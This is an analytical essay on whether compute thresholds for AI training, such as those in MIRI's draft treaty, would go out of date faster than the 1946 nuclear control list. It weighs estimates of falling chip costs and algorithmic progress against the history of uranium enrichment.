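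The reply about large clusters is therefore strongest against attempts to train a leading model from scratch and against industrial-scale AI research. It is weaker against distributed training, which doesn't need any single large site. It is weakest against distillation into small models and against released models, because a larger company has already done the expensive training and others need only a few chips to build on it.

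## Falling compute costs and more efficient algorithms

A list of safe AI activities needs different responses to cheaper chips and better algorithms, though people often describe both as AI getting cheaper. MIRI's schedule for registering clusters assumes that a dangerous model takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Cheaper chips let more people reach that number, which gives the authorities more owners to check. Better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, so the number would be too high even if the authorities tracked every chip in the world.

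Barnett judges that it would be difficult to undo the spread of chips that governments have lost track of, and almost impossible to undo algorithmic progress. Officials can in principle find and seize a hidden chip, but nobody can make researchers forget a method they have read about. Each trend also makes the other worse, because a better method is more useful to someone who already has unmonitored chips.

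### What a dollar of chips buys

In the latest hardware figures, from Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. The study covers 24 types of AI chip and sales from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch divided the total peak performance of all the chips sold by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. An older study, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found doubling times of about 2.5 years for graphics processors in general and 2.1 years for those used in machine learning. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because the newer one gives more weight to the chips on which buyers spent most.

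The 49 percent is an average over an uneven period. Performance per dollar rose by 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A three-year series with one large jump is a weak basis for predicting the next ten years. Individual chips have also become more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost in 2016, but is about 200 times as powerful.

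The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the trend continued, the same performance would cost about $150,000 in 2028 and $68,000 in 2030. Many more people could then own a cluster this fast, which would help anyone who wanted to link small clusters into a large one.

Cheaper chips explain only part of the growth in the largest training runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in these runs has grown about fivefold a year. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, the remaining growth of more than threefold a year has to come from developers spending more, training for longer or using their chips better.

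### What researchers mean by algorithmic progress

Researchers try to measure how fast the compute needed for the same results falls, and two models from the Chinese company Alibaba provide an example. Qwen2.5-72B took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which did better on standard tests and took about a tenth as much compute to train. If that rate held, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 40 a year.

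One pair of models is weak evidence, and Aaron Scher, the MIRI researcher who led the work on the draft treaty, chose this pair to check a larger analysis rather than at random. The newer model also produces many more tokens in each answer, so the extra compute it uses for inference offsets part of the saving in training.

Studies that compare many models have other problems. Developers often don't publish how much compute they used. Benchmarks, the tests used to measure performance, soon become too easy, so old and new models rarely have a useful one in common. Developers also tend to improve their methods and increase their compute at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, because the measurements also include the effect of better training data.

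### From 3 times a year to 60

For several years, the standard estimate was that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical formula to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two old benchmarks that measure how well a model predicts text. They found that the compute needed had halved about every 8 months (with a range of 5 to 14 months), or fallen by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

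Two other figures seem to confirm this, but one is a guess and the other measures the cost of running models, not of training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists both alongside the first. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4 a year, and a study of the prices of running AI models found a factor of about 3.

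The 2024 estimate has also become less certain with time. It assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which Anson Ho, the study's lead author, now calls clearly false. In his 2026 Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he reports Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for this assumption could make the estimated growth substantially faster or slower, perhaps as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the central figure stayed at about 3, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 64.

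Because benchmarks are useful only for a short time, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 of them into a single scale. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark, and B and C on a harder one, B's two scores let us compare A with C. The paper uses 1,324 scores to give each of 179 models a capability rating. GPT-4, from March 2023, is rated 1.60, and GPT-5 is rated 2.65. The ratings predict most benchmark scores fairly well but hide some differences. For example, Claude models are better at programming than their ratings suggest.

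To separate better methods from more compute, they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data behind it. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, made by the company Meta. The four models in each family differ in size but share the same methods, so any difference in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods was therefore worth as much as raising ln(training compute) by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 a year.

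This result depends heavily on 12 Llama models. The factor is 4 with k from the Llama 2 family alone, and 20 with k from Llama 3.1. A lower k means compute improves a model less, so better methods must account for more of the improvement. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, MIRI, 2025) gives the highest estimate, 16 to 60 times a year. It measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. Scher used an index of capability that averages ten benchmarks, from the company Artificial Analysis, and Epoch's estimates of training compute. For each level of the index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate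 of decline across these lines is a factor of 16 a year. An average with weights he chose himself gives 57, which he rounds to 60.

The lines for single levels range from a factor of 2 a year to about 30,000. A commenter on the post took this as a sign that the method was unreliable. He also argued that some lines were steep because they began with models such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher repeated the calculation without Grok 3 and another suspect model, and got 16 and 44. The commenter withdrew his claim that these two models explained the result, but he still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks.

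The two disagreed less about the future. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year somebody would match its score with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. The critic, working from Scher's data, predicted 3 × 10²³, about a thirteenth. Both thought the compute needed to catch up with an existing model falls by more than a factor of 3 a year. Anyone checking the predictions needs the index as it stood in 2025, because its makeup changes.

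After considering other studies, Scher himself expects a factor of about 20 a year rather than 60, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 2 and 200. In his 2026 essay, Ho estimates about 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, though he suggests his answer could change from day to day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2 to 6, citing a study from 2024.

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study stops in 2023 and covers only the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text. Later models improved a great deal through extra training after that run, especially training to reason at length. The 2025 Llama-based estimate includes some of this but leaves out distilled models, which are trained to copy a stronger model. Scher includes them because he wants to know how fast others can catch up in practice,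 and distillation is one way to do so.

The right figure for a list of safe activities depends on whether anyone has already reached the dangerous capability. If a company has trained a model with that capability, others know it is possible and may be able to learn from the model's output, so Scher's catch-up rate is the better guide. If nobody has, there is no stronger model to learn from, and developers working below the threshold will probably progress towards the capability more slowly. A ceiling that everyone obeyed would therefore remain effective for longer against capabilities that nobody had reached than against those of existing models.

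### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these rates rest on the assumption that a better method is equally useful to everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models. They took a modern Transformer, the design behind most current language models, replaced its newer parts one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same performance. Most single improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made the modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times.

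Even with generous allowances for improvements that could not be tested, such as better data, the total gain was less than a factor of 100. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found a factor of 22,000 over the same period.

Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. When the researchers trained both designs at several sizes, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, but 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a well-known model in 2023. At that scale, an early form of the Transformer was 352 times as efficient as the LSTM, and all the improvements together raised efficiency by a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 times a year. Two changes, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, accounted for 88 percent of the total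 gain on a logarithmic scale.

These figures come from the current version of the paper, which cites work from as late as September 2026. Epoch AI, discussing the paper earlier in the year, gave a total of over 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP and a yearly rate of 2.23 times. The yearly rate hardly changed, but the total is clearly sensitive to how one extends the trend. None of the experiments went beyond about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so everything above that is extrapolation. The study also covers no methods from after 2023.

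If Gundlach and colleagues are right, small developers have gained much less from better algorithms than large ones. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of algorithmic progress may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 they expect from better chips over the same time. This is reassuring about developers with very little compute, but less relevant to the runs that an AI list would permit. The 16-chip cluster in MIRI's draft performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in less than a second. The draft freely permits runs of up to 10²² FLOP, which is a million times more and close to the scale at which the study finds the large gains.

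The finding matters more for what would happen after governments imposed a ceiling. If many methods bring large gains only in large training runs, developers barred from such runs will benefit less from new methods and may not even notice the best ones. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. An AI list with a strict ceiling might therefore go out of date more slowly than past rates suggest. MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would still leave developers a good deal of room, because it is about 75 times the scale at which the study finds a 3,360-fold gain.

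Better data, however, could help small developers keep up. Ho doubts that changes in model design can explain a tenfold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which has a broadly similar design and came out less than six years earlier. He suspects that much of the progress comes from cleaner and more carefully chosen training data, including text that other models have written. He also points out that models improved over the past year although training compute hardly grew, which scale alone cannot explain. DistilBERT, an early model distilled from a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. A small developer with access to a strong model can make similar gains. The finding about scale therefore applies best to small developers who start from scratch, while those who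 can copy a strong model may keep up much better.

### How long a tenfold margin lasts

If danger begins at ten times the listed threshold, better algorithms would use up that safety margin in ln M / ln g years, with M = 10. The table also shows a hundredfold margin, which would last twice as long.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Tenfold margin lasts | Hundredfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
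| Gundlach and colleagues, at large scale | 2.1 times | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | Under 7 months | 1.1 years |

The estimates in the table differ by a factor of almost 30, but the lifetimes of a margin differ only by a factor of about 5 or 6, because the formula uses the logarithm of the rate. Still, the uncertainty within a single estimate matters. Ho's 80 percent interval is a factor of 2 to 50 a year, so a tenfold margin could last from seven months to a little over three years. At the bottom of the range from his 2025 study, the compute needed doesn't fall at all, and the margin would last forever.

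A list that had to stay accurate for ten years without revision would need a very large margin. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls by a factor of about 59,000 in a decade. If danger now began at 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would have to be about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, not much more than was used to train the protein model AlphaFold. MIRI's 16 chips would reach it in about three hours. If the yearly factor is 6, the margin would have to be about 60 million, and the same chips would reach the threshold in ten seconds. Drafters who expected either rate would in effect have to ban most AI training from the first day, including much harmless work.

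DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp illustrates the timing, whether or not the model is dangerous. Training it took 3.8 times the compute that MIRI's draft would allow under supervision. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, developers could train an equally capable model within that ceiling about 15 months after September 2025. At Scher's own estimate of a factor of 20 a year, they could do so after about five months. Training an equally capable model with less than 10²² FLOP, where nobody would be monitoring, would require a further 100-fold reduction. In total, that would take about five and a half years at the slower rate and two at the faster one.

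These calculations extend past trends, which the draft's limits on research are meant to slow. The later dates are also less reliable than the earlier ones, because a method that gives a fourfold saving may already exist, while a 380-fold saving would take a long series of further improvements. Barnett describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. In that case, he thinks, governments probably could no longer control AI through compute at all.

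### How soon others catch up

The margin formula gives only the feasibility date. The diffusion date depends on money and on what the leaders publish.

The two trends multiply to lower the cost of a given capability. If a capability requires $10 million of computing today, and algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and chips by 49 percent a year, it will cost about $112,000 after three years. Algorithms account for a factor of 27 of that drop and chips for a factor of 3.3. If algorithms instead improve by a factor of 6 a year, the cost falls to about $14,000. Chip prices therefore matter less than algorithms even for who can afford a given capability, as long as the followers have access to the better methods. If the leaders keep their methods secret and the followers can only buy cheaper chips, the same capability will still cost the followers about $3 million after three years.

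Many followers don't need to train anything, because they can download an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. An official who learned of a dangerous model on its release day would have, on average, about four months before a model with similar benchmark scores was free to download.

Companies that publish open-weight models also use large clusters, so a four-month lag does not mean that anyone has trained the model below a threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was nearly as efficient as any model with its score when it appeared, but training it still took almost four times the compute that MIRI's ceiling allows. Over four months, the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of about 1.4 if the annual decline is 3-fold, and 2.7 if it is 20-fold. The follower therefore saves some compute, but much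 less than most safety margins would allow for. An enforced ceiling would stop this kind of follower as well as the leader. Without one, people can download models with the capability long before small developers can train their own.

The average lag can also hide a long delay for particular skills. Open-weight models may do well on popular benchmarks but less well on a dangerous task that no benchmark covers. They would not catch up at all on a capability if every developer whose models had it refused to publish them.

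### How many models a fixed threshold would cover

Better algorithms allow dangerous models to fall below a fixed compute threshold, while larger budgets cause more models to exceed it. In April 2025, only two publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with about 30 above 10²⁵. By the end of 2028, Kumar and Manning expect 81 models above 10²⁶ (90 percent interval 45 to 148), and their median forecast for 10²⁵ is 165.

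They began with the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40 percent of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They divided this share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023, when the largest models took most of the training compute. The forecast would be too high if companies moved more of their compute to inference than assumed, or if training runs grew more slowly. Ho's remark that training compute hardly grew over the past year is a reason to take the upper end less seriously. But the count leaves out models that other companies have modified, which the rules may also cover.

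Whether 165 models would be too many depends on the purpose of the threshold. In 2023 the largest model in the data, Google's Gemini Ultra, took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a threshold of 10²⁵ picked out models near the lead. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year from there, the largest run in 2028 would take about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 16,000 times as much as a model just above the threshold. A rule meant for the leading models would by then also cover many models far behind them.

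If the threshold is meant to stop a fixed danger, it can cover many models without covering too many. It is too broad only if it includes large models that cannot do the dangerous thing, which might be true of some video generators. Kumar and Manning note that it is unclear whether the European Union's rules for general-purpose models apply to such systems.

Meanwhile, the threshold would miss models it was meant to cover. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will fall by a factor of about 56 between April 2025 and the end of 2028. Matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP at the start would then take about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 1.4 × 10²² if the yearly factor is 6.

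## Whether the AI list would age faster than the nuclear one

The argument for expecting an AI list to go out of date sooner has three premises:

1. The nuclear boundary held for decades.
2. The inputs that hold an AI boundary in place, above all the compute that a capability requires, change several-fold every year.
3. A boundary goes out of date as fast as its inputs change.

If all of this is true, a fixed list of safe AI activities would age faster than the 1946 nuclear list. That conclusion is probably right for much of the AI list, but the premises need a good deal of qualification.

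### How long the nuclear boundary held

In the 1960s President John F. Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts only ten states that have ever had them, although dozens could have built or acquired them. One of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal.

This record counts finished weapons. The 1946 entries were much less durable if judged by what people became able to do. The nuclear dates in the table count from March 1946, and the AI training dates count from September 2025, when DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp came out. The AI dates are based on the assumptions that this model's capability is the danger the list is meant to prevent and that the compute needed to reach it falls by a factor of 3 to 20 a year.

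| Entry | Feasibility date | Diffusion date |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors with "denatured" plutonium (safe in 1946) | Late 1940s to 1962, after about 3 to 16 years | No state had chosen such plutonium for its arsenal by 1997 |
| Uranium enrichment (restricted in 1946) | 1954 to 1962, after 8 to 16 years | Mid-1970s to 1987, after about 30 to 41 years |
| Radioactive tracers (safe in 1946) | Not reached after 80 years | Not reached |
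| AI training under supervision, up to 10²⁴ FLOP | After 5 to 15 months | About 4 months behind the leaders, through open-weight models |
| AI training without supervision, up to 10²² FLOP | After 2 to 5½ years | The same |
| Running existing AI models on a small cluster | When somebody releases or steals a dangerous model | Almost at once after a release |
| Using a finished X-ray model | None expected | None expected |

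The nuclear dates are historical, but the AI training dates are extrapolated from a trend, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is dangerous. The four-month lag also assumes that no government enforces a ceiling on training. Even so, the feasibility dates overlap. On the strictest reading, the plutonium entry failed after about three years, and the AI entry for unsupervised training might last at least that long. The large difference is in how quickly the technology spreads. Centrifuges took decades to reach poorer countries, whereas anyone can download a published model.

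The slow spread of nuclear weapons is also weak evidence for fixed lists, because governments kept changing the rules. In 1954 the United States stopped a German firm from selling centrifuges to Brazil. According to the National Security Archive (2015), those centrifuges would have taken many years to produce enough uranium for one bomb. The secrecy agreement followed in 1960. The political scientist Montgomery points out in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that governments strengthened export controls again after they discovered Iraq's secret programme and A. Q. Khan's network.

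### How fast enrichment became easier

The premise about AI inputs is better supported. Most estimates find that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, and one of the lowest is still about 2. But showing that AI moves faster also requires a nuclear rate for comparison.

The electrical power that an enrichment plant needs is a reasonable counterpart, because it largely determines how big and visible the plant is. The National Security Archive gives a figure of "hundreds, perhaps thousands" of megawatts for gaseous diffusion. If that means 200 to 2,000, the power needed fell by a factor of 50 to 500 in the 15 years to 1960, to four megawatts for a small centrifuge plant. That is a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 each year.

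This was one step change between plants of very different output, and spreading it over 15 years makes it look like a trend.

A Union Carbide study from February 1960 allows a fairer comparison. In *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons*, Levin, Hatch and Von Halle described two plants that would each make 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for at least one weapon. The first would use 2,400 centrifuges of an existing type, need about 3 megawatts and cost $36 million to build in the United States. The second would use 1,200 faster centrifuges, need 1 megawatt and cost about $6 million. They assumed that engineers could develop the faster machine within three years, largely by finding a stronger material for the spinning cylinder. On that forecast, the power needed would fall by a factor of 1.4 a year and the cost by a factor of 1.8.

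General Electric was much more optimistic. According to the Atomic Energy Commission, the company thought a plant drawing about one megawatt could make 500 kilograms a year after two or three years of development. Moving in three years from Union Carbide's existing machines to General Electric's plant would have reduced the power needed per kilogram by a factor of 30, or a factor of about 3.1 a year. That is as fast as some estimates of progress in algorithms. This comparison mixes two companies' assumptions, though, so it is best read as a sign of how little anyone then knew about the pace of change.

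After this burst, progress in small plants seems to have slowed greatly. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* quotes Kemp's 2014 figure of as little as $20 million for a plant that could make one bomb's worth of uranium a year. American consumer prices had risen about eightfold since 1960, so Union Carbide's $6 million would have been about $48 million in 2014 money. The real cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2.4 in half a century, or less than 2 percent a year. These are rough estimates for different designs, but they fit Kemp's account of a simple machine that hardly changed.

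Algorithms have been improving for longer without such a pause. At the low estimate of 2.1 times a year, 15 years of progress would reduce the compute needed for a capability by a factor of about 68,000, and at 3 times a year, by a factor of about 14 million. Enrichment power fell by a factor of at most 500 over the same length of time. Nobody knows whether algorithms can keep improving for 15 years, and a strict ceiling on training might slow them. If progress slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, most of the difference from enrichment would disappear.

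The chip performance that a dollar buys has recently grown by about 49 percent a year, close to the upper end of the range for enrichment power. The case that the AI list would age faster therefore depends mainly on progress in algorithms rather than on cheaper chips.

### When changing inputs move the boundary

Enrichment became far easier after 1946 without making radioactive tracers any more dangerous. The plutonium entry failed even though nothing it depended on had become cheaper, because weapon designers only had to show that they could use plutonium containing heavier isotopes. A categorical entry can therefore survive a large change in its inputs or fail without one, so the premise that a boundary ages as fast as its inputs change is false for such entries.

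It works better for threshold entries, where the safety margin also matters. If danger begins at ten times the threshold, the margin lasts about six to nine years when the resources needed fall by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year, as they roughly did for enrichment power. It lasts about two years when they fall by a factor of 3 a year, as for AI. A nuclear threshold would have lasted roughly three or four times as long as an AI threshold with the same margin, at least on the rough rate for enrichment power.

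Most entries on the 1946 nuclear list were categories, whereas the main entries in MIRI's draft treaty are numbers. Some of the difference in how fast the lists are expected to age therefore comes from the form of their entries. An AI list could use more categories, but only narrow ones, such as using a finished X-ray model, seem likely to last.

### Chips in the place of uranium

Advanced chips might play the role in an AI list that uranium played in the board's. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero are sceptical of the nuclear comparison, but in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) they accept that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs. They argue that nobody can train or run an advanced model without advanced chips, and report that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

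In one respect chips are easier to control than uranium was, because only a few companies can make the advanced ones. Levin and colleagues noted in 1960 that many countries could export uranium ore and that a small weapons plant would need only 25 tons of uranium a year. They thought a country with a nuclear power programme could divert this much unnoticed.

An AI list could use the bottleneck by reserving the manufacture of advanced chips for an international authority, as the 1946 division reserved mining. This entry would be categorical, so better algorithms would not directly make it wrong. Hatz describes a study of nuclear arms control in which Baker concludes that checking AI compliance might be no harder than problems inspectors have already solved. Baker's condition is that governments focus on things they can check, such as chips, and develop the methods and institutions in advance.

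Large training runs are also hard to hide. By MIRI's figures, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for about four months. The chips would draw roughly 10 megawatts, about the level at which satellites reliably detect data centres. If danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP, a government could not easily conceal the first dangerous run, and a list that banned such runs would be enforceable when it took effect.

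Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison with uranium because, in their view, AI has no input that governments can reliably keep from others. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. They also regard the concentration of chip-making as temporary, because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up. The skill to make slightly less advanced chips is already spreading. They add that progress may come to depend less on huge amounts of compute.

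Smuggling is an enforcement problem, so it doesn't make a list inaccurate. The spread of chip-making would, if the list relied on a few companies remaining the only suppliers. A more basic weakness in the argument from chips is that nobody knows the smallest number of chips a dangerous model requires. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in about four years. If it falls by a factor of 20 a year, that will take about 18 months. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred chips could do the training in four months on roughly 100 kilowatts, a thirtieth of what Union Carbide's 3-megawatt centrifuge plant would have needed.

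Investigators sometimes find small facilities. Montgomery reports that heat from centrifuges probably revealed a secret enrichment site at Kangson in North Korea. But a government that relied on finding large clusters could expect a delay of a few years, and only if danger begins well above the present ceiling in MIRI's draft.

### Why so few states built bombs

Earlier waves of nuclear technology did not lead to runaway proliferation, and Montgomery thinks this should make people sceptical of predictions that newer technologies will.

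He divides the spread of a technology into four stages. New users first get access to it (diffusion), then put it into production (adoption) and fit it into their existing programmes (integration). Other countries meanwhile try to contain or reverse the spread (stabilisation). The process can stall at any stage. For example, a drawing doesn't convey the practical skill its designers acquired by trial and error, and a government may lack suitable factories, competent management or a strong enough reason to continue.

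Montgomery tests this on Khan's network, where diffusion would be expected to speed up proliferation. The plans Khan stole were incomplete and inaccurate, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Pakistan had been planning a simpler, single-rotor centrifuge, and switching to Khan's design disrupted its plans. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the Pakistani centrifuge took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for programmes that developed a simple machine themselves. Iran inherited the same difficulties and could not test its first centrifuge of a new design until 2009.

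The customers also became easier to watch because they all used the same parts. American and British intelligence agencies infiltrated the network so thoroughly that in 2003 they could follow a shipment for Libya from the factory and intercept it at sea. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, "a nonproliferation success".

This conclusion depends on what the buyers would have done without Khan's designs. The designs probably delayed buyers who would otherwise have built simple centrifuges themselves, but helped any who would have given up. North Korea chose a better design from Pakistan and soon made the parts itself. Montgomery accepts that this has probably enlarged its stockpile, but adds that its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the network did not bring that test forward much.

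If a country could develop a simple centrifuge in two years without help, the technical barrier was already low. MIT News reports Kemp's finding that existing nonproliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. His argument that many states didn't need to buy the technology is compatible with Montgomery's explanation of why bought technology often disappoints. Neither argument shows that the 1946 list was accurate. Montgomery's evidence is mostly about how states use a technology once it exists, so it supports a late diffusion date but does little to establish when an activity first became dangerous.

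Montgomery's essay also discusses AI as something that might help or hinder the spread of nuclear weapons, but it does not cover how fast AI itself will spread. Some of the barriers he describes would still apply. Training a leading model takes practical skill and a complicated organisation, and somebody who learns from a model how to make a weapon still has to make it. But a downloaded model takes much less effort to adopt than a centrifuge drawing, because it already works. Montgomery also observes that digital technologies are much harder to keep from spreading.

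### Doubts about the comparison itself

Some scholars think comparing AI to nuclear technology does more harm than good. Horowitz and Kahn stress that AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas fission matters to international politics mainly as a weapon. They would look instead to bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero point out that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments only two. They would put more effort into agreements on how states behave than into restricting the technology.

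Klyman and Piliero also believe that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, which AI lacks, although the centrifuge fits this view poorly. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in her essay for RWTH Aachen that people draw such lines through political, legal and technical negotiation. In her account, states adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

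The critics Horowitz and Kahn describe the strategic value of nuclear weapons as binary, since even an old, crude bomb changes a country's position. AI, by contrast, becomes more useful by degrees. An entry on the nuclear list can therefore go out of date at a fairly definite moment, such as a successful test, while an AI entry may go out of date for one kind of harm years before it does for another. A single feasibility date for AI always depends on which danger its author has in mind, which complicates any comparison with a nuclear date.

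Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that differences can be instructive too. If a nuclear policy would not work for AI, it is useful to know why. But other scholars, she reports, have pointed out that the nuclear history is a single case. Nobody can rerun it to see whether a different list would have lasted longer.

Vermeer suggests that the nuclear model might work for AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, requires substantial resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. If AI were dangerous but accessible, he would look to the rules for genetic engineering instead. As better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, a capability that once required substantial resources could become accessible. A list that suited it at first would then go out of date, even though the capability had not changed.

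### Copied models and an unknown danger point

Trained models spread differently from bomb material. A country that helps another build a bomb has to move equipment, material or people, and Klyman and Piliero think other governments can notice this fairly easily. Nobody can recall a released model, and even a perfect system for tracking new chips would not help, because many people already have enough chips to run it. According to Hatz, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which favours hardware controls, concedes that the release of trained models has no direct nuclear parallel.

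Copying mainly helps existing capabilities spread. A published model gives others only what its developer has already achieved, so copying can't explain why a new capability would first appear below a threshold. That depends on the danger point, which is the second important difference between AI and nuclear technology. Every fission bomb needs a certain amount of fissile material. Designers can reduce that amount, but physics prevents them from reducing it to a trace. States did negotiate the legal lines, as Röhrlich says, but a doctor's tracer couldn't have become a bomb wherever they drew them. The 1946 board could therefore leave an enormous safety margin for some activities and expect it to last.

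Nobody knows where the danger point for AI is or how low it can go, so a new threshold may already be too high, or may be low enough to last for decades. Faster ageing is most likely for an AI threshold close to what leading models use. There is no good reason to expect a narrow category, such as the use of a finished X-ray model, to age faster than the nuclear category for tracers.

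## Whether every fixed boundary needs revision

The 1946 entry for radioactive tracers has lasted eighty years, so not every fixed line between permitted and dangerous work has to move. The weaker claim that somebody has to check every line is easier to defend, because people can seldom tell in advance which lines will last. The 1946 board was right about tracers and wrong about denatured plutonium, and few outsiders at the time could have predicted which entry would fail.

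### Lines that stay where they are

American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, which Bommasani and colleagues cite as an example of a threshold outside AI. Lead is poisonous because of how children's bodies work, and a new way of making toys doesn't change that. Doctors might find that smaller amounts are harmful too, but that would mean the limit was wrong from the start, not that it had gone out of date.

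*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by the language-model company Cohere, also argues that thresholds for low birth weight in medicine and collision risk near airports work because what they measure has a clear and well-documented relationship with the harm. Training compute is less directly related to harm. More compute tends to make a model more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous, but new methods can change how much compute a capability takes.

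A list can also avoid going out of date by naming particular objects. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which MIRI cites as a precedent, named the warships its parties had to scrap. Better shipbuilding could not make those entries wrong, but the entries did not cover ships built later. An AI list could likewise permit only named, tested models. It would not accidentally permit a stronger successor, though people might still learn to do more with a listed model.

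### Changing a number, a category or a purpose

If better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous capability needs to a tenth, regulators can divide their threshold by ten.

Changing the number does not always fix an outdated limit. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, for a program that recognised cats in pictures. Hooker (2024) recounts in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that researchers did the same task a year later with two CPU cores and four graphics chips. A limit on CPU cores would have failed within a year, and lowering it to two would have restricted most laptops. Regulators would have needed a new category, such as graphics chips. Inference now causes a similar problem for limits on training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that a threshold that also counted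 inference would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

Governments can also change what a rule is for. Officials may first use a threshold to identify which companies have the most advanced models, and later need it to keep everyone away from a particular danger.

### A very wide margin

A threshold set far below the suspected danger may not need to change for a long time. The best argument for setting it that low is that a threshold that is too low mainly prevents useful work, while one that is too high could, according to MIRI, be disastrous. MIRI also says that nobody knows what scale of training leads to dangerous capabilities.

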